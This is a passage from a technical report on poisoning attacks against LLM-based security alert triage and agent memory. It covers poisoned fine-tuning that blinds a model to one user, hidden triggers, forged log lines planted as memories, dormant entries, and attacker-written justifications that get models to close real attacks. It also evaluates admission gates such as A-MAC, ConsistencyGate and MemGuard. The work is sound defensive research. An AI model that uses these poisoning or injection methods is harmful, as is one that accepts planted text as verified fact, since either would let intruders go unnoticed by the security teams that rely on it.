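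### When the store is a set of model weights

A company can also fine-tune its triage model on closed cases, which means training the existing model further on them. What the model learns is then stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so there is no list of entries to read.

In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) tried to make models overlook malicious alerts from one user. They wrote 1,000 artificial alerts about suspicious programs, 850 of them harmless, and added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, labelled "harmless". They then fine-tuned two small open models on most of this data and tested them on other malicious alerts from Alice.

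| Model | General accuracy | Alice's malicious alerts labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, not fine-tuned | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice. In Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario, a security team adopts such a model because it scores much better than the untuned one.

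However, the table doesn't establish that the blind spot was limited to Alice. About 85% of the ordinary alerts were harmless, so a model that labelled everything harmless would score about 85% on them. The untuned Qwen model scored 17.3% and the poisoned models scored 82.7%. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the untuned model labelled every alert malicious and the poisoned models labelled every alert harmless. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the poisoned models handled malicious alerts from other users, which would show whether the blind spot extended beyond Alice. Even the clean Qwen model missed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts, so poisoning raised that model's miss rate by less than the poisoned version's 100% suggests.

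The attacker in this study also controlled the labels. An intruder who could cause events but not label them would have to generate many harmless alerts from Alice's account and hope the model learned to trust the name. Karlsen and Eilertsen didn't test this.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied an attack on a malware classifier. The attacker adds a particular set of features to harmless programs and uploads them to a public platform where the defender collects samples. Analysts correctly label the programs harmless. After retraining, the classifier should associate the added features with harmless software, and the attacker then adds them to malware.

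The defender in this study uses a drift detector to pick the most unusual new samples, has analysts label them and adds them to the training data. This is a sensible use of analysts' time, but it also lets an attacker get samples into the training data, since anyone can upload something unusual. To succeed, the malware has to get past both the classifier and the drift detector, and Yang and colleagues found that attacks that worked on the classifier didn't always work well on the drift detector. To isolate the effect of poisoning, they assumed that every sample added during retraining came from the attacker, which favours the attacker.

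A much smaller share can corrupt a model's weights. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted a hidden trigger in a network intrusion detector by poisoning as little as 0.001% of its training data. The detector still worked almost normally on clean data. Karlsen and Eilertsen also cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that poisoning a language model takes nearly the same number of documents regardless of the model's size or how much clean data it has.

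This seems to contradict the result for averages, where an attacker with 5% of the data achieved almost nothing. The likely explanation is that a neural network can learn a separate response to a rare feature, and honest data contain few or no examples of it. The attacker supplies a tiny share of the whole dataset but can supply nearly all the examples with the trigger.

The same reasoning applies to a known-good entry. If an intruder invents a new program name, the intruder causes every event under that name, however much legitimate activity the rest of the log contains. A rule for counting evidence would therefore have to depend on who caused the events that match the proposed pattern.

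Replacing a poisoned model may not be enough if the data that poisoned it remain. Some detectors keep a replay buffer of old examples, which they mix into each new round of training to retain what they learned earlier. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes this buffer as stored, trusted data used in every future update, so one corruption carries into later updates. In the backup case, the 20 brochure transfers would stay in the buffer with their correct labels, and each new model could learn the same false lesson from them.

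## Scoring a candidate entry before it is stored

A memory system can score each entry its model proposes and store only those above a cutoff, which researchers call admission control. Three systems published in 2026, A-MAC, ConsistencyGate and MemGuard, do this in different ways. They were designed for chat assistants and task-solving agents, so how they would work in a triage classifier has to be inferred.

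In the backup case, the log contains a genuine note that the nightly backups run between 01:00 and 03:00. If the model writes "between 01:00 and 05:00", the candidate entry is garbled. If the intruder gets the sentence "Nightly backups now also go to a second storage provider" into a log field and the model copies it correctly, the entry is forged.

### A-MAC: a weighted score for usefulness

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, describe A-MAC, which rates each candidate from 0 to 1 on five features:

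- Utility (U) is a language model's estimate of how useful the information will be later.
- Confidence (C) measures how closely the candidate's wording matches something in the conversation. It uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.
- Novelty (N) is 1 minus the candidate's similarity to the closest existing entry.
- Recency (R) is exp(−0.01·t), where t is the number of hours since someone mentioned the information. It halves about every 69 hours.
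- Type (T) comes from fixed rules that rate lasting information, such as a preference, above a passing state.

The total score is a weighted sum,

S = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T,

with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and cutoffs on labelled conversations and kept the one with the best F1 score, which here combines precision (the share of stored entries that were worth storing) with recall (the share of worthwhile candidates that got stored). The best cutoff was 0.55.

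In a test on 225 candidate entries from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations, A-MAC reached 97.2% recall, 41.7% precision and an F1 of 0.583. A-mem, the best earlier system in the test, had an F1 of 0.541. A-MAC also took 31% less time per candidate.

A-MAC does modestly better than storing everything, which gave an F1 of 0.529 in a separate test of different cutoffs. The reported precision and recall imply that 36 of 100 candidates were worth storing. With the cutoff at 0.55, A-MAC stored 34 of those 36, but also 49 of the other 64.

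The F1 scores are also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues report 0.482 for personal conversations, 0.338 for professional ones, and 0.583 for the whole test set of 225, which contains only these two groups. The F1 of a combined set always lies between those of its parts, so the same policy can't have produced all three figures. The lead over A-mem is smaller than this discrepancy, so it is weak evidence that the policy is better.

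A-MAC is mainly designed for usefulness. Removing the type feature lowered F1 by 0.107, while removing the confidence feature lowered it by only 0.015. Torres and colleagues criticise A-MAC for considering only utility, not memory poisoning. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the confidence feature is meant to keep out statements the model has invented. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't test A-MAC against an attacker.

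The garbled backup entry would probably pass. If one of its 12 words is wrong, the other 11 still match in order, so its confidence is about 0.92. The forged entry would score higher. It matches the log exactly, is recent and novel, and describes a lasting arrangement that matters for future alerts. With equal weights and invented ratings of 0.9 for utility, 1 for confidence, 0.6 for novelty, 1 for recency and 0.8 for type, it scores 0.86.

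With the same ratings but a confidence of zero, the entry would still score 0.66 and pass. In a weighted sum, high ratings on other features can make up for a complete lack of evidence. A gate meant for security would need a separate minimum for confidence.

### ConsistencyGate: asking whether the context supports the entry

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, point out that a false memory can be just as useful, new and recent as a true one. If a conversation says that Alice graduated in 2012, a memory that says 2015 gets nearly the same usefulness score. Their gate therefore scores only how well the context supports the candidate:

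1. The memory system extracts a candidate m from a context c, such as a conversation turn or the output of a tool.
2. A language model reads m and c and rates the support from 0 (none, or a contradiction) through 0.5 (partial or ambiguous) to 1 (full). Its instructions forbid it to use outside knowledge.
3. The gate asks K times and averages the ratings: p = (s₁ + … + s_K)/K.
4. The system stores m if p is at least a threshold τ. Zhang and Li recommend K = 5 and τ = 0.7.

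If a developer can't tune the threshold, it can rise as the store fills:

τ* = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) · |M|/C,

where |M| is the number of stored entries and C is the store's capacity.

Suppose the model rates the garbled backup entry 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, because the log supports the starting time but not the end. The average is 0.54, so a fixed threshold of 0.7 rejects it. A threshold that rises from 0.4 to 0.8 as the store fills to its limit of 500 entries is 0.48 at 100 entries and 0.72 at 400, so the gate accepts the entry until the store holds 175 entries and rejects it after that. An error accepted early stays in the store because the gate doesn't rescore old entries. In Zhang and Li's synthetic test, 5.9% of the entries stored with a rising threshold were false, compared with 1.2% with the fixed one.

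The forged entry would get five ratings of 1, since the log says exactly what the entry says. No threshold would keep it out.

The 1.2% comes from a test with 1,000 correct and 1,000 false candidates, using the model Qwen2.5-32B. The gate didn't reject any correct candidates. Zhang and Li treat this result as an upper bound, because the contexts were short and clear and the same model had generated the false candidates.

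The researchers also ran two tests on collections of real conversations. The second collection, MSC, contains shorter conversations in which people describe themselves. They took true facts, changed one detail in each, and presented both versions to the gate. They report precision and recall, from which one can calculate how many true and altered facts the gate stored.

| Model | LoCoMo: correct facts stored (of 50) | LoCoMo: false facts stored (of 50) | MSC: correct facts stored (of 41) | MSC: false facts stored (of 41) |
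|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29 | 15 | 38 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30 | 7 | 38 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26 | 11 | 39 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34 | 8 | 38 | 18 |

On LoCoMo, the gate stopped most of the false facts but also rejected a third to a half of the correct ones, often because the evidence was indirect or spread over several turns. On MSC, it kept nearly all the correct facts but let in 34% to 63% of the false ones. The tests were small and used models that are no longer among the strongest, and a better model would probably make fewer mistakes. Gemma and Scout also used the rising threshold, which may have made them look worse.

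Asking the same model for more ratings barely helped. In the synthetic test, going from one rating to ten lowered the share of false entries from 6.9% to 5.6% with Qwen and made almost no difference with the other models. This result and Canale's repeated run both suggest that five ratings from one model provide much less information than five independent ratings would.

One of the errors is especially relevant to known-good entries. Zhang and Li had changed the date of a dance class, but the extracted candidate left the date out, and the gate gave it the full score. A text can fully support a candidate that omits one of its details. If signed transfers by the backup program are approved in the log, and the entry drops the word "signed", a model might well rate the support as high, even though the entry then also covers the intruder's transfers.

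### Support from the context is not truth

A statement can be false because someone wrote something false into the log or because the model misstated the log's contents. ConsistencyGate checks for the second problem. Even a perfect version of it would accept the forged backup entry, because high agreement between an entry and its context only shows that the model copied the context accurately.

This can be put in terms of probability. Passing a gate multiplies the odds that an entry is true by

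P(pass | true) / P(pass | false).

With Llama 3.3 on LoCoMo, the gate stored 68% of the correct facts and 16% of the false ones, so an entry's passing multiplied the odds that it was true by about four. An exact copy of a forged log line passes as often as an exact copy of a genuine one, so the score provides no evidence about whether someone forged the line.

In the tests on real conversations, the gate did reject many false facts that a speaker had stated outright, but it was comparing each candidate with a memory store where the researchers had already put the correct facts. If it had compared the candidate with the turn it came from, that turn would have supported the false fact.

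A triage system could do the same if it had a reliable record of where the backups go. An entry claiming that the backups had moved would then conflict with the record, but so would a true entry written after the company changed providers. The sentence in the backup case wouldn't conflict with the record, because it says that backups *also* go to a second provider.

Zhang and Li warn that people may treat memories that pass the gate as verified facts, when the gate has only compared them with a source that could be unreliable.

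An agent's own summaries can make the problem worse. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent can turn text from an untrusted web page into a note in its own words. A later check of the note's content misses the problem because the note doesn't show where the text came from. In the backup case, the classifier's summary of Monday's alerts might repeat the forged sentence, and on Tuesday the gate might use that summary as the context. The attacker can also plant several statements that agree with each other, so agreement should count only if the sources are independent. Against A-MAC, the attacker doesn't need several statements, because its confidence feature uses only the single best match in the conversation.

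Dash and colleagues give the example of a poisoned entry that reads like a plausible network policy. They argue that the system can recognise it as poisoned only by checking it against what the agent is authorised to store. For the backup entry, that would again mean looking for an approved change ticket.

### MemGuard: keeping the score with the entry

A gate normally discards an entry's score after accepting or rejecting the entry, so one that barely passed has the same influence as one that passed easily. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the score with the entry instead.

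MemGuard learns lessons from completed tasks, such as fixing a bug or filling in a web form. After each task, a verifier (another language model call) reads the record of what the agent did and rates it from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid, and whether the lesson applies more generally. MemGuard converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them into a reward. It also calculates a confidence value and assigns the label "success", "failure" or "uncertain". If the reward is close to the 0.45 to 0.65 range, or the ratings differ a lot, the verifier may read the record again, once focusing on the evidence and once on what could have gone wrong.

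A lesson becomes active only if the reward is at least 0.70 and the confidence at least 0.60. MemGuard rejects the others, holds them for later, or turns them into warnings about mistakes to avoid. The reward, confidence, label and time of verification then stay attached to the entry and affect two later decisions:

- When MemGuard ranks entries for retrieval, relevance adds up to 0.40 to an entry's score and verified quality up to 0.25, while the verifier's doubts subtract up to 0.30. A doubtful entry can therefore lose to a less relevant but better supported one.
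- When two similar entries recommend different actions or have different labels, MemGuard decides between them by label, then reward, then confidence, and only then by which is newer.

Wang and colleagues tested MemGuard with four language models on four benchmarks, and it had the highest average success rate in all 16 combinations. They also tested a filter-only version, which used the same verifier but discarded its output after deciding whether to store an entry. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, one model solved 50.5% of tasks with the best earlier memory system, 52.0% with the filter alone and 58.4% with MemGuard. With the other three models, the filter alone provided most of the gain there. Keeping the verifier's output seems to help, but how much depends on the model and the task.

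The most useful result for judging such a gate comes from a check of 800 verifier decisions, which showed that the verifier had wrongly approved 60 records. Wang and colleagues had aimed to include 320 approvals in the sample, so roughly one approval in five was probably wrong. MemGuard's other rules kept 38 of the 60 out of active memory, whereas a plain filter would have let them all in. Of the 22 that became active, 18 were later retrieved, 12 influenced what the agent did, and six were associated with a failed task.

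MemGuard would help less in the backup case. The verifier rates the record of the whole task, then a model writes the entry, which inherits that rating. If the model changes 03:00 to 05:00 while writing, the incorrect entry gets the same high rating as a correct one. MemGuard requires each entry to cite the part of the record it is based on, but doesn't describe a second check that the wording matches. It is better suited to lessons from work that went wrong, such as a closure that relied on another server's logs.

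The forged entry would also score well. Suppose the classifier reads the forged sentence, closes the alert and proposes the entry. The verifier receives a finished task, a log line that supports the verdict and a lesson that applies every night. Ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 4 give a reward of 0.94. This result is too clear to trigger the extra reading for risks, which is the one that looks for unsupported assumptions.

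Keeping the score then helps the attacker, because the high reward makes the forged entry more likely to be retrieved. If a later, correct entry contradicts it but receives a reward of only 0.85, the forged entry takes precedence. MemGuard also favors entries that the agent has reused successfully, and in triage, a wrongly closed alert that nobody reviews could look like a success.

### Tests with deliberate errors and attacks

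Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zhang and Li report an adversarial test. The closest test is by Wang and colleagues, who randomly changed 30% of the verifier's labels. In the WebArena example above, MemGuard's success rate fell from 58.4% to 52.1%, while the filter's fell from 52.0% to 43.5%. This is decent evidence that MemGuard tolerates random errors. But an attacker would cause errors in the entries that matter, and Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee protection against adversarial errors.

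Some evidence about attacks comes from tests of similar but simpler gates. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called *MemPoison*, which is separate from the attack of the same name. Each of its 1,227 cases starts with a harmless history, adds the attacker's content through a normal channel such as a tool's output, and later gives the agent a related task. The team tested ten language models with several defences, including a consistency check and a language model that judges each candidate before storage.

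The cases fall into three groups. In the first, a single entry is openly false, such as a claim that a company's service has moved to the attacker's address. In the second, the attacker splits the claim into several statements that each seem harmless. In the third, the attacker uses a dormant entry, much like the sleeper memories that Pulipaka and colleagues studied. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

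| Defence | Single false entry | Split over several entries | Dormant entry | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Consistency check | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Language model as judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Combination of defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

These are large reductions, and the consistency check only lowered the agents' accuracy without an attack from 94.4% to 93.7%. A gate is worth having, even though it can't establish that an entry is true. Torres and colleagues also report that their defence, which combines a stricter policy for saving memories with a screen on retrieved ones, greatly reduced the success of their email attack.

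The rates are probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve. Gao and colleagues fixed the cases before the evaluation, so they didn't adapt the attacker's text to each defence. The harmless history may also have contained facts that contradicted an openly false entry, which would make that entry easier to catch.

Planting a false known-good entry is most like a dormant attack, since the entry does nothing until a matching alert arrives. The consistency check still let 27.8% of dormant attacks succeed. An intruder who can write to the log can also try more than once. If four differently worded attempts each had a 27.8% chance of success and were independent, at least one would succeed 73% of the time.

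## How much evidence a new known-good pattern needs

A scoring gate can check that an entry is consistent with its context, but not that the next event matching it will be harmless. How sure a security team has to be that the event will be harmless depends on how much damage a mistake would do.

### A threshold from costs

Let p be the chance that an event matching the pattern is an attack, L the loss from a missed attack and r the cost of a review. A known-good entry saves r on every matching alert and loses L with probability p. Suppressing the alerts pays only if

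p · L < r, or p < r/L.

In the backup case, suppose a review costs $20 and a theft costs $200,000. The chance that a matching transfer is an attack must then be below 1 in 10,000. With 480 alerts a year, that limit works out to an average of 0.048 attacks a year, or about one every 21 years.

The formula assumes that a review would catch the attack and that nothing else would. If analysts recognised only half of such thefts, a review would prevent half the loss, and the limit would double to 1 in 5,000. Suppressing the alert does less harm if a different alert would reveal the theft, and more if the entry lets the same intruder steal several times.

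Automated triage often uses much looser limits. In Canale's pipeline, a language model needs a confidence of 0.9 to close an alert. Taken literally, this allows a 10% chance that the alert is an attack, which is 1,000 times the limit in the backup case.

Canale also trained a small triage model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point, and closing an attack lost 1 point. Sending an attack to review earned half a point, and sending a false alarm to review earned nothing. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p points on average and sending it to review earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. With a 5-point penalty for closing an attack, the threshold is 15%. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would require a penalty of about 10,000 points.

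Raising the penalty may not be enough, though. Before this training, the model closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had never seen. After training, it closed 43–86% of them across six runs. The five-fold penalty lowered the figure from 57% to 43% in one pair of runs and raised it slightly in the other. Canale suspects that the reward trained the model to close too many alerts, but couldn't establish this. The trained models also gave every answer a confidence of 0.9, so these scores couldn't be used to distinguish safe closures from dangerous ones. It seems wiser to calculate p outside the model and enforce the limit in ordinary code.

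### What a clean record can establish

If each of n independent events has a chance p of being an attack, the chance of seeing no attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. So after n events with no attacks, 3/n is an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, a result called the "rule of three". *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form, −ln(α)/n for a confidence level of 1 − α.

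The team needs about 30,000 clean cases to get the bound down to 1 in 10,000. The backup alert provides 40 a month, so collecting them would take more than 62 years. After one month the bound is about 7.5%, and after a year it is still 0.6%. If the true rate were 0.6%, suppressing an alert would save a $20 review but add about $1,250 in expected losses.

Observing zero events doesn't mean the risk is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits this point in medicine to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 work, and it also applies to alerts. In the sample that Tsegai and colleagues used, one detection rule fired on the start of encrypted connections and raised 276 alerts, three of them caused by attacks. If those alerts arrived in random order, the first 40 would all be benign about 62% of the time. In those cases,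 a write rule that required 40 benign alerts before recording the pattern as known-good would suppress the alerts for all three attacks.

Reviewers also have to actually examine the 30,000 cases. A case that someone closed by accepting the AI's verdict with one click may not count. If reviewers recognise only a fraction d of attacks, the bound becomes 3/(d·n). The best of the five triage approaches that Tsegai and colleagues first tested caught 59.6% of attacks, and at that rate the team would need about 50,000 cases.

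Most teams also consider many patterns and propose entries only for those with no attacks so far. If a team does this for 100 patterns, some of the 95% bounds will probably be wrong. A simple correction divides the 5% error by 100, which raises each bound to about 7.6/n and the requirement to 76,000 cases per pattern. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* proposes a smaller correction that accounts only for the events that never appeared.

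### How much depends on the prior

The upper bound is the highest rate consistent with the record. It is usually well above the best estimate of p, so using it in the cost formula is cautious. A Bayesian calculation gives an estimate instead, but the team has to state what it believed before seeing any cases.

A convenient way to state this is a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b work like numbers of attacks and harmless events that the team had already seen. After n clean cases, the estimate of p is

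a / (a + b + n).

The table shows how many clean cases would bring the estimate down to 1 in 10,000.

| Prior | Estimate before any cases | Clean cases needed | Time at 40 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | about 10,000 | 21 years |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 9,000 | 19 years |
| Beta(0.1, 99.9) | 0.1% | 900 | 2 years |
| Beta(0.01, 99.99) | 0.01% | none | none |

The two middle priors give the same initial estimate, but Beta(0.1, 99.9) needs only a tenth as many cases as the other. It puts most of its weight on rates extremely close to zero and a little on much higher rates, and a short clean record is enough to make those higher rates unlikely. A team that uses the last prior has assumed the answer before seeing any cases.

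Past data help only if they come from similar alerts. In Tsegai and colleagues' sample, none of the 433 alerts about successful mail logins came from attacks, while all 187 alerts from a rule about web-server errors did. The average attack rate across all rules would be a poor prior for either rule.

### Events that an attacker can produce

Both calculations assume that the cases are random draws, but an intruder who is preparing a theft can choose them. The useful comparison is then between two explanations for the record, that the pattern is harmless and that someone is preparing an attack:

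odds of preparation after the events = odds before · P(events | preparation) / P(events | harmless).

An intruder can produce clean transfers at least as reliably as an honest backup job, so the ratio is about 1. If the team put the chance of preparation at 1% before seeing any transfers, it should still put it at 1% after seeing 40 of them, or 30,000.

A clean record is some evidence against impatient intruders. If half of all intruders would steal something in the first month, a clean month lowers the 1% probability of an intruder to about 0.5%. The other half are waiting for the known-good entry, so further clean months are no evidence against them.

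At the prices above, the company might reasonably accept even a 1% chance of one theft in the coming year, because the expected loss would be $2,000 and the entry would save $9,600 in reviews. But the case for the entry would depend entirely on the team's initial guess of 1%. That guess could become too low once the entry exists, because an intruder who learns about it has a new reason to use this route.

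### Agreeing verdicts and empty searches

Repeated verdicts from one model aren't independent either. In one approach, Tsegai and colleagues had the same model investigate each alert three separate times and took a majority vote. This approach missed 54.2% of the attacks, while a single quick pass missed 40.4%.

All five approaches used the same model, and 26 of the 225 attacks got past all five. If their misses had been independent, one would expect at most about nine. Their agreement was still some evidence that an alert was harmless. Of the 905 alerts that all five labelled harmless, 2.9% were attacks, compared with 18% of the whole sample. But 2.9% is almost 300 times the limit in the backup case.

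Searches that found nothing were even weaker evidence. Across the five approaches, investigations that retrieved no records led to 937 correct closures and 211 closures of attacks. Attacks made up 18.4% of these closures, about the same as their share of all alerts. The models still treated an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless. One approach dismissed 30.3% of the attacks when at least one search returned records and 98.6% when none did.

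### A judge that needs a reason to close an alert

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a triage system that sets a higher standard for closing an alert than for escalating it. One language model gathers evidence and gives a verdict, and another looks for errors and gaps in that verdict. A third, called the Judge, makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. The Judge may close an alert only if it can explain why the activity is benign, the investigation is sufficiently complete, or the alert itself contains no sign of an attack. It may not close an alert merely because the searches found no further threats.

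On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks. It sent 18.4% of the alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the five earlier approaches. Only about 12 of the 230 escalated alerts were benign, so nearly all of the extra work was justified. AIDA made an average of 4.8 queries before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, whereas the earlier approaches made about the same number for both.

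The improvement comes from the whole system, and the Judge probably contributed little to catching attacks. It overturned 31 verdicts, each time clearing a benign alert that the first model would have escalated. In a test on 300 alerts, the first model alone caught as many attacks as the full system. However, the first model's instructions also described closing an alert as the riskier decision and allowed confident closures only for alerts with a benign explanation or no suspicious content, so requiring a reason may have helped at that stage. Tsegai and colleagues didn't test AIDA without the requirement, so its separate effect is unknown.

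The requirement also works only if the model can apply it. In the smaller test, AIDA caught 92.6% of the attacks when it ran on Qwen3.5 9B, but only 9.3% when it ran on Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of similar size. In a second simulated company, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. For the one it missed, the search returned only the alert itself, and all three models accepted that as enough evidence.

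Whether closures of this quality could support a known-good entry again depends on how common attacks are in the queue. Seven of the 1,017 alerts that AIDA closed were attacks, or 1 in 145. With the same error rates, the figure would be about 1 in 3,100 in a queue with 1% attacks and 1 in 32,000 in a queue with 0.1%. Only the last figure is below 1 in 10,000. All three figures are for alerts that AIDA investigated, whereas a suppression rule would close later alerts without investigation.

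### Explanations that an attacker can write

A classifier that looks for a benign explanation may find one that the attacker supplied. Canale had a language model play an attacker who writes text into fields such as a program's path or the justification for a request, sees the verdict and tries again. Excluding attacks that the triage model closed without any added text, the smaller Gemini model closed 22% of the attacks after the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% after the first attempt and no more after three further attempts. The successful texts gave plausible reasons for the activity, such as work that another team had supposedly authorised, sometimes with a ticket number.

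AIDA's instructions don't specify who must have written the explanation, and Tsegai and colleagues didn't test the system against misleading text. The requirement would be much safer if the explanation had to come from a source the attacker can't write to.

Canale's simulated company shows how this can work for emergency access, which lets an engineer skip the normal approvals. The engineer types a justification into a text field, and one of the successful texts was in that field. A detection rule checks whether the on-call system paged anyone in the past hour and does not use the justification. An intruder can type any justification, but would have to break into the on-call system or cause a real outage to produce the page.

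### What the backup entry would need

An approved change ticket could explain the backup transfers. The classifier would have to look up the ticket in the company's ticket system and check that its servers, destination and hours match the transfer, because an intruder could write a made-up ticket number into a log field. Tsegai and colleagues mention change records and approved maintenance as context that one could add to AIDA.

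Suppose a genuine backup has a matching ticket 95% of the time and an intruder's transfer has one 0.1% of the time. With these invented figures, finding a ticket lowers the chance that the transfer is an intruder's preparation from 1% to about 1 in 94,000. One ticket lookup would then provide stronger evidence than any number of clean transfers.

The 0.1% figure is realistic only if the ticket system is well protected. An insider may be able to open a ticket and find a colleague who approves it without reading it. In one of the attacks in Canale's simulation, the approval comes seconds after the request.

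Agreement between sources can make up for weaknesses in any one of them, provided an intruder would have to break into each separately. The backup server's log and a central copy of that log count as one source, because the same machine wrote both. The backup controller's record of the jobs it scheduled and the storage provider's record of what arrived would be better sources. If the controller started a 100 GB job and the provider received 100 GB in the company's account, an extra 60 GB leaving the server would need another explanation. If one administrator account can alter both records, the second adds little evidence.

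A little evidence suggests that separate sources help. When Canale's attacker targeted seven attacks in the complete pipeline, Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two, but each attack also had another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

The entry itself also needs better conditions. The table assumes that the intruder controls one backup server and nothing else.

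| Condition in the entry | Can the intruder meet it? |
|---|---|
| The program has the backup program's name | Yes, by renaming a file |
| The transfer starts between 01:00 and 03:00 | Yes, by waiting |
| The server belongs to the backup group | Yes, the intruder is already there |
| The data go to the usual storage provider | Yes, by renting space there |
| The program has the publisher's digital signature | Yes, by running the genuine program |
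| The data go to the company's own account | Only by sending the data to the company |
| The backup controller scheduled the job and its size | Only by breaking into the controller |

The original entry contains only the first four conditions. Adding the signature would stop an intruder who uses a different program, but not one who runs the real program with a different destination. Requiring the destination to be the company's own storage account is probably the most valuable condition, because an intruder who met it would only be sending the data to the company. The classifier must get the account number from the provider or another system outside the server, because the intruder can falsify the server's log.

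Including the hour still helps because it limits how much the entry covers. In one test, Canale added volume baselines to the pipeline to detect unusual copying between data centres. Baselines that compared each transfer with others at the same hour found 7 of 14 attacks. Baselines that ignored the hour found 2, and all ten of their false alerts came from backup traffic during the nightly backup window. Canale designed these baselines after noticing that the pipeline missed such attacks, so they might do less well on attacks they weren't designed to catch.

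Counting clean cases discourages such narrow patterns. If the 40 monthly alerts come equally from four servers, an entry for one server is supported by only ten cases, and the upper bound rises from about 7% to 26%. Merging the servers lowers the bound without adding any evidence about each one. A ticket lookup doesn't create an incentive to merge them, because the ticket can name the servers it covers.

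Three of the 225 attack alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' sample came from log lines identical to benign ones apart from the time and a process number. AIDA missed all three. Any pattern that used only those lines would have to treat the attacks and the benign events alike, whichever fields it used.

### The case for a looser threshold

A strict threshold keeps harmless alerts in the queue. Tsegai and colleagues cite studies in which analysts missed attacks as the number of alerts rose. In Canale's simulation, where analysts could handle only ten false alarms a day, one pipeline's recall fell from 62% to 32% when the company was ten times as large, because the larger company produced more background activity.

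The $20 in the cost formula can be too low if the analysts are already working at capacity, because reviewing a backup alert then means skipping another alert. If that other alert has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack, skipping it costs $200 in expected losses, and the limit for the backup pattern rises to 1 in 1,000. This is a good reason to tolerate more risk, but even the looser limit would take 3,000 clean cases, or more than six years, and transfers that an intruder could have made still wouldn't count as evidence.

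Reducing the number of reviews can also mean that fewer attacks are contained. Canale simulated a team that reviewed every alert and contained 32 of 73 attacks, with 76 reviews a day. When the system acted on the model's confident verdicts and left the rest to people, it contained only 17 attacks, but did so faster and with 6 reviews a day. However, the simulated reviewers never got tired, and 76 reviews at 30 minutes each would take 38 hours of work a day.

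Cheaper reviews would ease the conflict. AIDA cost about $0.11 per alert and escalated 1.2% of the benign ones, so with a $20 human review, handling a harmless alert would cost about $0.34 on average. If those rates held for the backup alerts, the monthly bill would fall from $800 to about $14. A suppression rule would then save so little that it would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 580,000 matching transfers were attacks. The company could spare its analysts most of the work and still check every transfer, but the check would have to include the ticket lookup, since a plausible text can mislead the model.

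## Quarantine and promotion of new entries

Quarantine allows time to gather evidence about a candidate entry, because much of it doesn't exist yet when the classifier proposes the entry and the rest takes time to collect. Until quarantine ends, each transfer that matches the backup entry still raises an alert and gets a full review.

### What an entry may do in each state

The table describes one way to organise this for a triage classifier.

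| State | What the entry may affect | What moves it on | Who may move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Nothing | A complete record of its conditions, source and reason | The classifier or an analyst proposes it, and ordinary code admits it to quarantine |
| Quarantined | Only a test record of what it would have closed | Passing every test, or failing one | Code can reject it, but only an analyst who didn't propose it can promote it |
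| Active | Verdicts on matching events | Reaching its end date, or evidence that it is false | Code lets it expire, and any analyst can revoke it |
| Expired | Nothing | A new proposal with new evidence | Anyone who may propose an entry |
| Revoked | Nothing, except that it blocks identical proposals | A new proposal that answers the reason for revoking it | An analyst, never the classifier |

Memory systems for AI agents already contain most of these parts, under various names. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with eight states. A record advances from "raw" through "tentative", "validated" and "committed" to "action-safe", and it can also be quarantined, superseded or revoked. The code rejects any move that isn't on a fixed list. Riskier tasks can read from fewer states, and by default no task can read a quarantined record. Hiding a quarantined record is safer than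 showing it to the classifier with a warning, because such a warning didn't stop every false claim in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment.

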